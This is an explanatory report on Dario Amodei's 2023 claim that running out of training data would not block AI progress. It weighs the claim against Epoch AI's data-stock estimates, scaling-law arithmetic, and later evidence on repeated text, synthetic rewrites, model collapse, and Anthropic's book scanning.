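# Dario Amodei's 2023 reply to the objection that AI will run out of training data

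## The argument that training data will run out

In the August 2023 podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why a shortage of training data would not hold AI models back. Amodei guessed that it would not be a "blocker".

The worry about running out of data comes from how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. Language models handle text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model goes through a huge body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Amodei told Patel he thought this simple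 exercise could teach a model so much because it has to get the sum right to continue "two plus two equals", and has to work out what a character believes to continue some stories.

Researchers track pretraining by the loss, which is the model's average prediction error. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, text and compute, and researchers call this regularity a scaling law. (They count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations.) By Amodei's account the curve is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, though nobody has a satisfying explanation of why, and the moment at which a model picks up a particular skill is much harder to foresee. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use a version of the law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

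L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the error that no model can remove, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. If training data runs out, D stops growing, the third term stays constant, and no model, however large, can get its loss below E + B/D^β.

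Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs roughly 6 × N × D operations. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a bigger model and more text. The best split lets D grow as compute to the power α/(α+β), which is about one half because the two exponents are close. Amodei gave the same rule that month in an interview with the investor Anjney Midha for a16z's *AI Revolution* series, published as *Improving AI* (2023). He said that n times the compute needs the square root of n times the data and a model larger by the same factor, so a hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times the text. He meant this as reassurance that models would not get much more expensive to run. He described the parameters to Patel as a bucket and the data as water.

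Hoffmann and colleagues also introduced the commonly used ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, and training at that ratio is called compute-optimal. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed larger models. The ratio is a rule of thumb, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) lists several papers that question it, one because of its wide confidence intervals and another because of inconsistencies between the methods behind it.

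According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The text needed for compute-optimal training grows with the square root of compute, so it increases about 2.2-fold each year. People do not write twice as much each year, and a company cannot order more human text the way it orders more chips, so demand will eventually exceed supply. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues that developers cannot simply make up the difference with text that models write, because outside fields like mathematics and code there is no objective way to check its quality.

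### When the text runs out

Epoch has made the best-known attempt to predict when training data will run out. It estimates how much human text exists, projects how fast training datasets will grow, and finds the year in which the datasets would be as large as the supply of text.

The first version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected dataset growth in two ways. One extended the historical trend, in which language datasets doubled about every 16 months. The other applied the square-root rule to forecasts of available compute. The paper estimated the supply of data by combining five rough models, based on quantities such as the number of internet users and the size of web crawls. This gave a stock of between 7e13 and 7e16 words (70 trillion to 70 quadrillion), growing by about 7% a year. Reaching the top of that range would require something like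 recording every phone call and text message in the world.

Most of this text is low quality, though, and developers preferred books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages, which peer reviewers, editors or readers who vote on links have already screened. Villalobos and colleagues added up digitised books, papers and public code, assumed that these make up 30 to 50% of a good dataset, and estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text. The largest training sets at the time already held 2 trillion words. Projecting the historical trend gave a median exhaustion date of mid-2024, and they judged that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. They expected low-quality text to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

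People repeated these dates more often than the caveats. In their own summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), the same researchers called their assumptions "unrealistic" because they had assumed constant trends and no major gain in data efficiency. They estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, based on the average answer from a poll of a few colleagues.

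In the June 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), most likely in 2028 if developers train compute-optimally.

Two findings by other researchers account for most of the change. The first was that carefully filtered web text trains models better than the curated collections did, and because there is far more of it, the estimate of good text rose about fivefold. The second was that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss of benefit, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Applied to the old estimate of roughly 10 trillion tokens, the two factors together give 100 to 250 trillion, most of the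 way to the new figure. Because the 300 trillion figure is adjusted for quality and repeated use, it is not a count of distinct words on the web, and it could change again if either adjustment does.

The date also depends on how developers choose to train. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company with many users may train one on much more text than the compute-optimal amount, which is called overtraining. Meta's Llama 3-70B had about ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. If everyone overtrained fivefold, Epoch's estimated stock of text would last until 2027. If everyone overtrained a hundredfold, it would last only until 2025. A developer short of text can do the reverse and put extra compute into a larger model. Epoch calculates that this provides at most the equivalent of a further hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off, as the formula for the loss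 implies.

Epoch's researchers expected efforts to get round the limit to succeed, because scarcer text would attract more investment in them. They thought the likeliest solutions were synthetic data (text that models write), learning from images and other kinds of data, and better data efficiency. Private text from closed platforms and messaging apps could bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimated that using it would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half. They also thought that it would seriously harm privacy and that no single company could collect all the text. Press coverage was gloomier. Fortune (2024) reported co-author Tamay Besiroglu's comparison to a gold rush that depletes a finite resource, and his warning that the field might struggle to keep up its pace afterwards. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still described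 finding data as a challenge that developers should be able to overcome.

### The sceptic's shortfall

*Will scaling work?*, an essay Patel published in December 2023, four months after the interview, gives a much harsher estimate. It is a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. Epoch had asked when the text would run out, while the Skeptic asks how much text a really useful model would need. His standard is a model reliable enough to write a scientific paper, because such a model could begin to automate AI research. He estimates that training it would take 1e35 FLOP and says that, with compute-optimal training, this would require five orders of magnitude more data than anyone seems to have.

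The Skeptic worries that people hear five orders of magnitude as a factor of five, when it is a factor of 100,000. He grants that algorithms will become more efficient, that images and video will help, and that developers can reuse their text. But he treats each of these as a one-off gain that cannot keep up with exponentially growing demand. That leaves self-play, in which a system learns from experience it produces itself. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo could learn from its own games because it could tell who had won, but a system has no comparable way to tell whether a new piece of reasoning is correct. Self-play also takes a great deal of compute, and the 1e35 target already requires nine orders of magnitude more than the largest models of 2023 used. Patel was more optimistic than the Skeptic, and gave 70% odds that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to human-level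 AI by 2040. But he agreed that the approach was in deep trouble if neither self-play nor synthetic data worked.

The weak point is the 1e35 figure, which goes back to Barnett and Besiroglu. They asked how low a model's loss would have to be before an expert could no longer tell its text from a human's over the length of a scientific manuscript. The gap between the model's loss and the irreducible error E measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge, so if the gap halves, the judge needs about twice as many tokens to be confident. Human judges are slower than ideal ones by a factor that Barnett and Besiroglu could only guess at (most of their distribution lies between 10 and 290). The scaling law then converts the required loss into compute.

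Barnett and Besiroglu called their result a "(soft) upper bound" and the estimate highly speculative. It is an upper bound because a model whose papers nobody can distinguish from human work must be competent, but a model can be competent long before that, just as a program can play excellent Go in a style nobody would mistake for a person's. A reader in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that Patel had turned "at most" into "at least". Another replied that Patel had taken the number as a central estimate, and the first reader largely withdrew the charge, while still expecting the true requirement to be far lower. That expectation seems right to the extent that a skill can be taught with less data than it takes to imitate skilled people perfectly. At best, the Skeptic has shown that one very demanding route to a paper-writing model needs an impossible amount of text.

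### A worked example

Even accepting the compute figure of 1e35, the size of the shortfall depends heavily on which stock of data one counts. The calculation below is this report's own and uses only the two rules above. If compute C = 6 × N × D and D = 20 × N, then C = 0.3 × D², and D is the square root of C/0.3. For C = 1e35, this gives about 5.8e17 tokens, or 580 quadrillion. That is about 1,900 times Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion, a huge gap but about one-fiftieth of the Skeptic's. The Skeptic's factor of 100,000 implies a stock of about 6 trillion tokens, close to Epoch's 2022 figure for high-quality text. Epoch's 300 trillion estimate did not exist when Patel wrote.

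The same formula can be used in reverse to calculate how much training compute a given stock of data can support. For 300 trillion tokens, the limit is 0.3 × (3e14)², or 2.7e28 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch knows of, at about 5e26 FLOP, is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in mid-2025. The limit is 54 times higher. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach it two and a half years after Grok 4's release, around the turn of 2027–28.

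| Stock of text, in tokens | Shortfall for a 1e35 FLOP run | Largest compute-optimal run | Date at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion (high-quality text, 2022 estimate) | 58,000 times | 3e25 FLOP | late 2023 |
| 100 trillion (low end, 2024 estimate) | 5,800 times | 3e27 FLOP | late summer 2026 |
| 300 trillion (central, 2024 estimate) | 1,900 times | 2.7e28 FLOP | turn of 2027–28 |
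| 1,000 trillion (high end, 2024 estimate) | 580 times | 3e29 FLOP | mid-2029 |
| 3,000 trillion (with private platforms and messages) | 190 times | 2.7e30 FLOP | late 2030 |

The dates change much less than the shortfalls. Ten times as much text supports a hundred times the compute, but at the current pace developers increase compute a hundredfold in just under three years. If they overtrain at five times the optimal ratio, the stock of text supports a fifth of the compute and runs out exactly one year earlier.

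The inputs to this calculation are less certain than the arithmetic. Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth in compute, which puts the central date anywhere from autumn 2027 to spring 2028. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, keeps the fivefold figure. But the growth is uneven. Epoch AI has pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5. About a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI thinks may stop lengthening after 2027. In the second half of 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest run on Epoch AI's public list, although on trend some developer should have exceeded it several times over by then. A developer may have done so without disclosing it.

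The starting point is also uncertain, because Epoch AI had to estimate the Grok 4 figure from xAI's public statements, which are often vague. The figure also includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, so this compute uses very little human text. If reinforcement learning made up half of the total compute, the central date would be about five months later.

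## What Amodei answered, and what he left unsaid

Running out of data came up twice in the interview, a few minutes apart, and Amodei raised it first. Patel had asked what he would blame if scaling stopped working before models reached human-level intelligence. Amodei distinguished practical shortages from faults in the theory. He said developers could run out of data. He did not expect this, "for various reasons", but said that if you looked at it "very naively", "we're not that far from running out of data". Developers could also use all the available compute and find it was not enough. He would not bet on either outcome but thought both were possible.

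Amodei thought a fault in the theory was very unlikely. The network's design might be wrong. Older designs such as the LSTM could not look far back in a text, whereas the transformer, which current language models use, can. If the design was fine, he would suspect the loss. Training lowers the average error over all tokens, so it mainly reduces the largest sources of error. But programming well may depend on a few rare tokens that hardly affect the average. Training could then keep lowering the loss without teaching the model what people wanted from it.

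Patel asked what could replace next-word prediction in that case. Amodei said developers would have to try "some kind of RL", such as learning from human feedback or from a fixed objective. He warned that this would slow them down, because someone has to design what the training rewards, whereas next-word prediction is "there for you".

Patel only then returned to data and asked why it was unlikely to be the constraint. In a sixteen-second answer, Amodei said there were "various possibilities" but that "for a number of reasons I shouldn't go into the details". He said the world had many sources of data and that there were many ways to generate it. "My guess is that this will not be a blocker," he said. "Maybe it would be better if it was, but it won't be." Patel asked whether he meant multimodal data, which includes images, sound and video as well as text. "There's just many different ways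 to do it," Amodei replied, and Patel moved on.

Amodei did not name synthetic data, self-play or reinforcement learning in this answer, though people often remember it as a bet on them. Synthetic data is a fair guess at what he meant by generating data, and self-play is a plausible one. Reinforcement learning fits less well, because he had discussed it a minute earlier as a slower replacement for next-word prediction.

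Amodei did expect reinforcement learning to matter. He told Patel that in 2020 he had wondered whether developers should do as much of it as pretraining, but larger models kept improving without it. He still thought that models would need it to carry out long tasks, and that it would "become a thing" once they began to act in the world. But he did not expect the long tasks to need much extra compute, a guess that now looks wrong given how xAI trained Grok 4. He never suggested in the interview that reinforcement learning could make up for missing text.

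Amodei also didn't rely on models learning more from less data. Patel asked whether it was worrying that models needed so much text, and Amodei called this "one of the remaining mysteries". He estimated roughly that a person encounters hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, while models train on hundreds of billions to trillions. He said someone might find a way to close the gap, but he didn't think it mattered as long as scaling continued.

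### Why a limit might be "better"

Amodei did not explain this remark and Patel did not ask, but other parts of the interview suggest a reason. The week before, Amodei had told the US Senate that models might be two to three years away from enabling large-scale biological attacks, and he told Patel the chance of this could be 50-50. When Patel asked about future training runs costing $10 billion, Amodei replied that the dangers at that scale might lead companies or governments to decide "not to scale as fast as we could, which we support". A shortage of data would have slowed every developer without an agreement or a law.

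He had reasons to be ambivalent, though. In a conversation that month, Midha asked him why Anthropic scaled its models so efficiently while arguing that this should not happen "very fast". Amodei described a system of gates in which a developer must show that a model has certain safety properties before moving to the next level of capability. He also argued that the safety methods that had worked best used AI. If so, a limit on models would hold back some safety research too.

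The "maybe" in Amodei's 2023 remark should be taken seriously, because his ambivalence lasted. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a late 2024 article, quotes him as saying that with every new model he wonders, "never sure in relief or concern", whether it will turn out to be no better than the last. But in a 2025 Big Technology profile, he said he got "really angry" at people who called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. He said his father had died for lack of cures that could have come a few years earlier.

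### How the answer acquired its details

Patel connected the reply to self-play. In his December 2023 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the Believer says that almost all the researchers he talks to at the big AI labs are confident they will get self-play to work, but that confidentiality keeps them from telling him why. He then quotes Amodei's answer in full as another example. A reader who saw the quotation there would naturally assume it was about self-play.

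The newsletter Interconnects mentioned a "general rumor" that Anthropic used a great deal of synthetic data, and linked it to Claude 2.1 giving fewer wrong answers and more often declining questions it could not answer. Anthropic had already made one use public in its Constitutional AI method, where a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the results. Hyperdimensional's *Synthetic Data in AI* points out that those exchanges are synthetic data. But they are used after pretraining to teach a model how to behave, not to replace the web text used in pretraining.

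By spring 2024 Amodei was talking openly about synthetic data. Hyperdimensional reports that he told CNBC such data could be used to build an "infinite data generation engine".

He gave the fullest version that November, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Fridman asked, much as Patel had, what the reason would be if scaling slowed. Amodei began with data, which he said "could be a limit that we run into". He called this "definitely possible" but said he would bet against it. He thought the internet might hold hundreds of trillions of words, which agrees with Epoch's estimate from that June, but that much of this text was repetitive or written only to attract search engines.

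This time he said how developers might overcome the limit. Anthropic was working on synthetic data, and he guessed that other companies were too. A model could produce more text of a kind that developers already had, or create data from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did. That version of DeepMind's Go program went from no ability to above human level only by playing against itself. He also mentioned reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and described this as "another kind of synthetic data coupled with reinforcement learning". He guessed that one of these methods would work, or that other sources of data would turn up. He did not address the Skeptic's objection that most reasoning, unlike a game of Go, has no clear winner.

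Amodei also told Fridman why he was generally confident. Critics had once said that models would learn grammar but not meaning, or would write sensible sentences but not sensible paragraphs. Each time, developers had found a way round the problem or scaled past it, and running out of data was the latest such argument. He admitted that this was "nothing but inductive inference". The inference is also weaker for data, because the earlier critics doubted what a model could learn from text, and developers could prove them wrong by training bigger models on more text. They can't solve a shortage of text that way. Amodei accepted in the same interview that a shortage could halt progress when he compared scaling to a chemical reaction that stops when one ingredient runs out.

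By February 2026 reinforcement learning was central to his account. In Patel's second interview, *Dario Amodei*, he said that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains" and that Anthropic was seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". Patel had pointed out that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known. Amodei cited other companies' results on mathematics contests, where scores rise by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in training time. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide range of tasks, but he gave no evidence for this.

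He now also described reinforcement learning as a kind of data collection. He recalled that the original GPT of 2018, trained on a narrow set of about a billion words of fiction, did not generalise well, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, did. He thought reinforcement learning was broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He said developers built practice tasks to get "a whole bunch of data" from which models would generalise, not to teach each skill separately. He kept a small doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check. Patel wondered why companies were building so many of these tasks by hand if models would soon learn on the job. This work closely resembles the design work that Amodei had warned in 2023 would slow developers down.

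### Secrecy and self-interest

In August 2023 none of this was public, and listeners had only Amodei's word that there were good reasons. He also had a financial interest in the answer. The following month, Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) described Anthropic as a company that had "just received billions from Amazon and Google". Amodei was predicting that the cost of the most expensive models would rise from about $100 million to perhaps $10 billion by 2025. Few investors would pay for that if they thought the training data was about to run out. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel's Skeptic objects that "vibes" from people with an "emotional or financial interest" in scaling are no substitute for evidence.

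People usually reply that secrecy was normal, and they are right. Later in the interview, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic shared each of its methods for making training more efficient only with the employees who needed to know it. He compared this to how intelligence agencies divide up their secrets, and urged other AI companies to do the same. A researcher at one of the labs complained to Patel that nothing worth reading got published any more.

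This explains the silence but does not make the forecast more credible. A company with a proven way to generate training data would have kept quiet about it, and so would a company with only a few promising ideas. Amodei also had a stake in the outcome, which gave him a motive to sound confident whether or not he was right. It counts slightly in his favour that he raised the data problem before Patel asked about it. The reply was still weak evidence for an outsider in 2023. It was mainly useful as a public prediction that people could check later, although he gave no date or number to check it against.

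### What there is to check

The reply contains two factual claims and a forecast. The first claim, that other sources of data exist, is plainly true, but it leaves open how much data they hold and whether developers can use them. The second, that developers can generate data, is also true, since any chatbot can produce endless text, but it leaves open whether a model trained on such text gains new abilities. The two claims together are not enough to support the forecast that data will not block progress. The extra data must also be good enough and keep growing as fast as demand, which Patel's Skeptic thought impossible.

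"Blocker" is also ambiguous. Amodei had introduced the problem as a lack of data "to continue the scaling curves", which suggests a narrow forecast that pretraining would go on improving models as before. But he also told Patel that those curves were already "starting to bend", while performance in practice kept rising more or less in a straight line. That suggests a broader forecast that models would keep improving by one method or another. If text ran short and developers turned to reinforcement learning instead, only the broader forecast would be right.

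Lockwood makes a related criticism in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. In an early 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that, despite talk of AI "hitting a wall", its abilities had shown a "smooth, unyielding increase". Lockwood replies that this reinterprets the scaling laws, much as people reinterpreted Moore's law, the rule about steady progress in computer chips, so they could keep saying it held.

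The criticism has some force, because in 2023 Amodei treated reinforcement learning as what developers would turn to if the simplest kind of scaling failed, and by 2026 he counted it as scaling. But the broader meaning was already present in the 2023 interview. He described an unpublished document of his, which he dates to 2017, that listed seven things that make models improve, though he could remember only six. The list included the quantity and quality of data, and the choice of what to train for, with reinforcement learning and next-word prediction as his two examples.

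## Whether human text ran short, and how developers stretched it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish how many tokens they train their models on. The best public figures come from open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their developers usually describe the training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025) give figures for models from two Chinese developers, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) repeats the figure for Alibaba's Qwen3. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) covers a model from the American company Arcee, and *Motif 3* (2026) covers one trained on a good deal of Korean text. The figure for the last model is calculated from percentages in the data table of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

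| Model | Training tokens | Share of Epoch's 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 11% |
| German-English model (2026) | about 23 trillion | 8% |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 17 trillion | 6% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 5% |
| Motif 3 (2026) | 12.5 trillion | 4% |

Plenty of text seems to be left on these figures, although Epoch's 300 trillion tokens include a two- to fivefold allowance for training on the same text more than once. Without that allowance, the stock is 60 to 150 trillion tokens. Some people who prepare training data put the usable supply far lower. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026), a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, estimates that developers can get about 15 trillion tokens of filtered text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and might license another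 one to three trillion from forums and publishers. DeepSeek used nearly twice that total, so by Tramel's estimate a developer of its size has already run out of good text that is easy to get. All six models also used more than the roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text that Epoch estimated in 2022. Epoch's early forecast of when developers would need more than this stock was about right, but progress continued after they did.

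The largest disclosed dataset did not grow between 2025 and 2026. If it had kept pace with the 2.2-fold yearly growth that compute-optimal training calls for, it would now be close to 80 trillion tokens. Either a shortage of text or a shortage of chips could explain the lack of growth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Training it took about 1e25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. If xAI had spent all of Grok 4's compute on compute-optimal pretraining, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, or about 90 trillion at five times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. These are rough guesses at what a leading closed lab might use.

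### What people in the field say

The best-known statement that text is running out came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has his own company, Safe Superintelligence. In December 2024 he told NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that pretraining as the field knew it would end because "we have but one internet", as Tramel quotes him. A year later he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research would follow. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do. This second claim goes further than the first, because it could be true even if there were another internet to train on. Sutskever has an interest in the answer, since his company is betting on new research.

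That same month Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 was as big as any his team had seen, and added, "No walls in sight!" Amodei said in February 2026 that pretraining was still bringing gains. In July, *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the Chinese model's scaling was about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, and credited changes to the network along with better training and data recipes.

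In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue writes that AI is "entering a data-limited regime" and will soon reach the limits of public text. The essay puts the supply at about 300 trillion tokens. This probably isn't a separate estimate, since it matches Epoch's figure.

These statements can all be true if developers have learned to get more out of the same text. Sutskever and willdepue are talking about how much human text exists, while Vinyals and Amodei are talking about how good the models are.

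### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to do that is to train on the text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much this helps. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that had read 178 billion different tokens once. They summed up their results in a formula for the effective amount of data:

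D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of extra passes after the first. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15, that sets how fast repeats lose their value. Under the formula, four passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and the limit is 16 times, however many passes are made.

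Later work found that heavy repetition can harm a model. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated training with a single pass over the same text and with training on the same amount of fresh text. In about a quarter of the cases where the single-pass comparison was possible, repetition left the model worse than one pass would have. The 2023 formula can't produce that result. A second pass was still worth 87 to 102% of fresh text. At the usual 20 or so tokens per parameter, repeated text fell to half the value of fresh text after about five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter this took about ten, so repetition suits developers who overtrain small models.

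Repeating text suits frontier developers less. When Chai and Xiong kept the text fixed and made the model bigger, the best number of passes over the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Tramel adds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more easily, meaning that they memorise their training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Each part of the network is trained on only a fraction of the tokens, and in practitioners' experience more than about two passes hurts these models more than ordinary ones.

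But the limit also depends on how developers train their models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens and as much computing as it could use. With standard settings, larger models and more passes over the text eventually made the loss rise. They then used up to 30 times the normal weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and makes memorising harder, and the loss kept falling as models grew. They did better still by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. By their estimate, the standard method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match the best result. A single small model trained to imitate eight of these models kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so users would not have to run all eight.

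If this gain carried over to Epoch's whole stock, it would be like having about 1,550 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion. At the current growth in compute, that would delay the shortage by about two years. Kim and colleagues' projections suggest that the gain holds with more data, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 165,000 times as many tokens as their main experiments.

In practice, developers train on their best text more times than on the rest. The data table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* lists four passes over 133 billion tokens of mathematics from the web, five over a specialised collection of 271 billion tokens, and only two over several sets of synthetic text about code.

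### Having models rewrite the web

A developer can also have a model rewrite human documents, for example as tutorials or as questions and answers. The facts come from the original, and quality is easier to check because developers can compare the two versions.

This is now a large part of pretraining. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens collected for Arcee's model, and about 6.5 trillion of those synthetic tokens were rephrased web text. About 70% of the text for Motif 3 came from Nemotron, a family of NVIDIA datasets that includes a good deal of synthetic text. Rewriting also takes relatively little computing, because a small model can do it. Tramel calculates that producing 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 15% as much computing as training an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens.

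Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested how much rewriting helps. They varied the share of rewritten text from none to all, and counted the compute used for rewriting toward each model's budget. In their first set of experiments, human text was plentiful and a separate model, SmolLM2, did the rewriting. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest, at 1e22 FLOP. This was partly because the rewriting model stayed the same size, so the compute it used mattered less as the budget grew.

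The largest model, with 22 billion parameters, used only a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute but predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better. So a model trained on rewrites can surpass the model that wrote them.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the biggest gains probably came from human text that SmolLM2 had trained on and the new model had not. Roberts and colleagues measured loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. Adding rewrites barely improved the score on Wikipedia text, from 0.726 to 0.716, but cut it from 1.106 to 0.694 on computer code. SmolLM2 had trained on far more code than the human text in the experiment contained. A frontier lab has no model trained on a wider range of text than its own to draw on in this way.

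Their second set of experiments is closer to a frontier lab's situation. The developer had only 5 billion tokens of web text, and the rewriting model was the same size as the new model and had trained on the same text. With human text alone, a 3-billion-parameter model began to get worse after three passes. Mixing in rewrites gave a better result than the best run on human text at every model size they tried.

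That experiment added no new facts to the data, so the gain must have come from learning more from the facts already there. A likely explanation is that a model trained on several wordings of a fact learns the fact instead of memorising a sentence. Tramel cites a result from the Kimi K2 report that fits this explanation, where training once on each of ten different rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite.

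The benefit is limited, though. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, made 32 rewrites of each document, which helped about as much as having 1.48 times the human text. Joining the versions into one long document, or adding explanations to the original, raised the figure to 1.80. By the square rule, 1.8 times the text supports about 3.2 times the compute, or roughly nine months of growth at the current rate. Patel's Skeptic predicted one-off gains of this kind, and he seems to have been right about repeating and rewriting.

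### Model collapse

People often object that models trained on the output of other models get steadily worse. The standard demonstration is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained each model on text generated by the previous one. In Tramel's summary, the models lost rare material and their output became more uniform.

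Rare facts are lost first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a thousand, and a model writes a new collection of 1,000 documents. Even if the model reproduces every frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the new documents will contain the fact. A model trained only on this collection can't learn the fact, so it will be missing from every later generation too. Common facts survive easily, but a rare fact could be lost in each new generation.

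If developers keep the human text in the training data, the facts in it stay available. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), compared replacing old data with model-made data and adding model-made data to it, and found that adding prevents collapse. When a model fits a line to noisy points, for example, each new batch of model-made points brings its own random error. If each batch replaces the last, the squared errors add up as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, without limit. If the batches accumulate, the second is half of the data and the third is a third, so their squared errors count for only a quarter and a ninth as much. The sum is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64, even though the human share of the data keeps shrinking.

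Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, looked for collapse in more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters. They found no sign of it with rewritten web text. A mixture of one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster on large datasets, while rewrites alone were no faster. (Their web text was unfiltered, so part of the gain may simply have come from cleaning it up.)

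Textbooks that a model wrote from scratch did worse than rewrites. Training on these textbooks alone gave a much higher loss in many subjects, and mixing them with web text produced some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. A mixture with one-third textbook text eventually helped, but one with two-thirds made the model worse than web text alone. This fits the explanation above, because a rewrite keeps the rare facts in its source, which an invented textbook tends to leave out.

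Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic text. Developers may do many rounds, and they also collect model-written text from the web unintentionally. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced pages for this reason, and Roberts and colleagues used only web pages from before 2023. Collapse is therefore a poor argument against rewriting, but it is good reason to expect new web pages to add less to the supply than their number suggests.

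### Anthropic's books and conversations

Developers can also look for human text that isn't on the public web. Anthropic's search for books is unusually well documented because authors sued the company in 2024. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. willdepue cites the scanning project as an example of how labs will get text once the free supply runs out.

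Books improve the quality of training data more than they increase its quantity. If a book has about 130,000 tokens, seven million books contain about 0.9 trillion tokens, less than 3% of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on. But books are long and carefully edited, and many were never on the open web.

Conversations with users provide more training data as more people use the product. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its terms for consumers, but not business customers, so that it could train on people's chats and coding sessions unless they opted out, and keep that data for up to five years. Chats show what people want from a model and where it fails them, but Claude wrote much of the text, so only part is new human writing.

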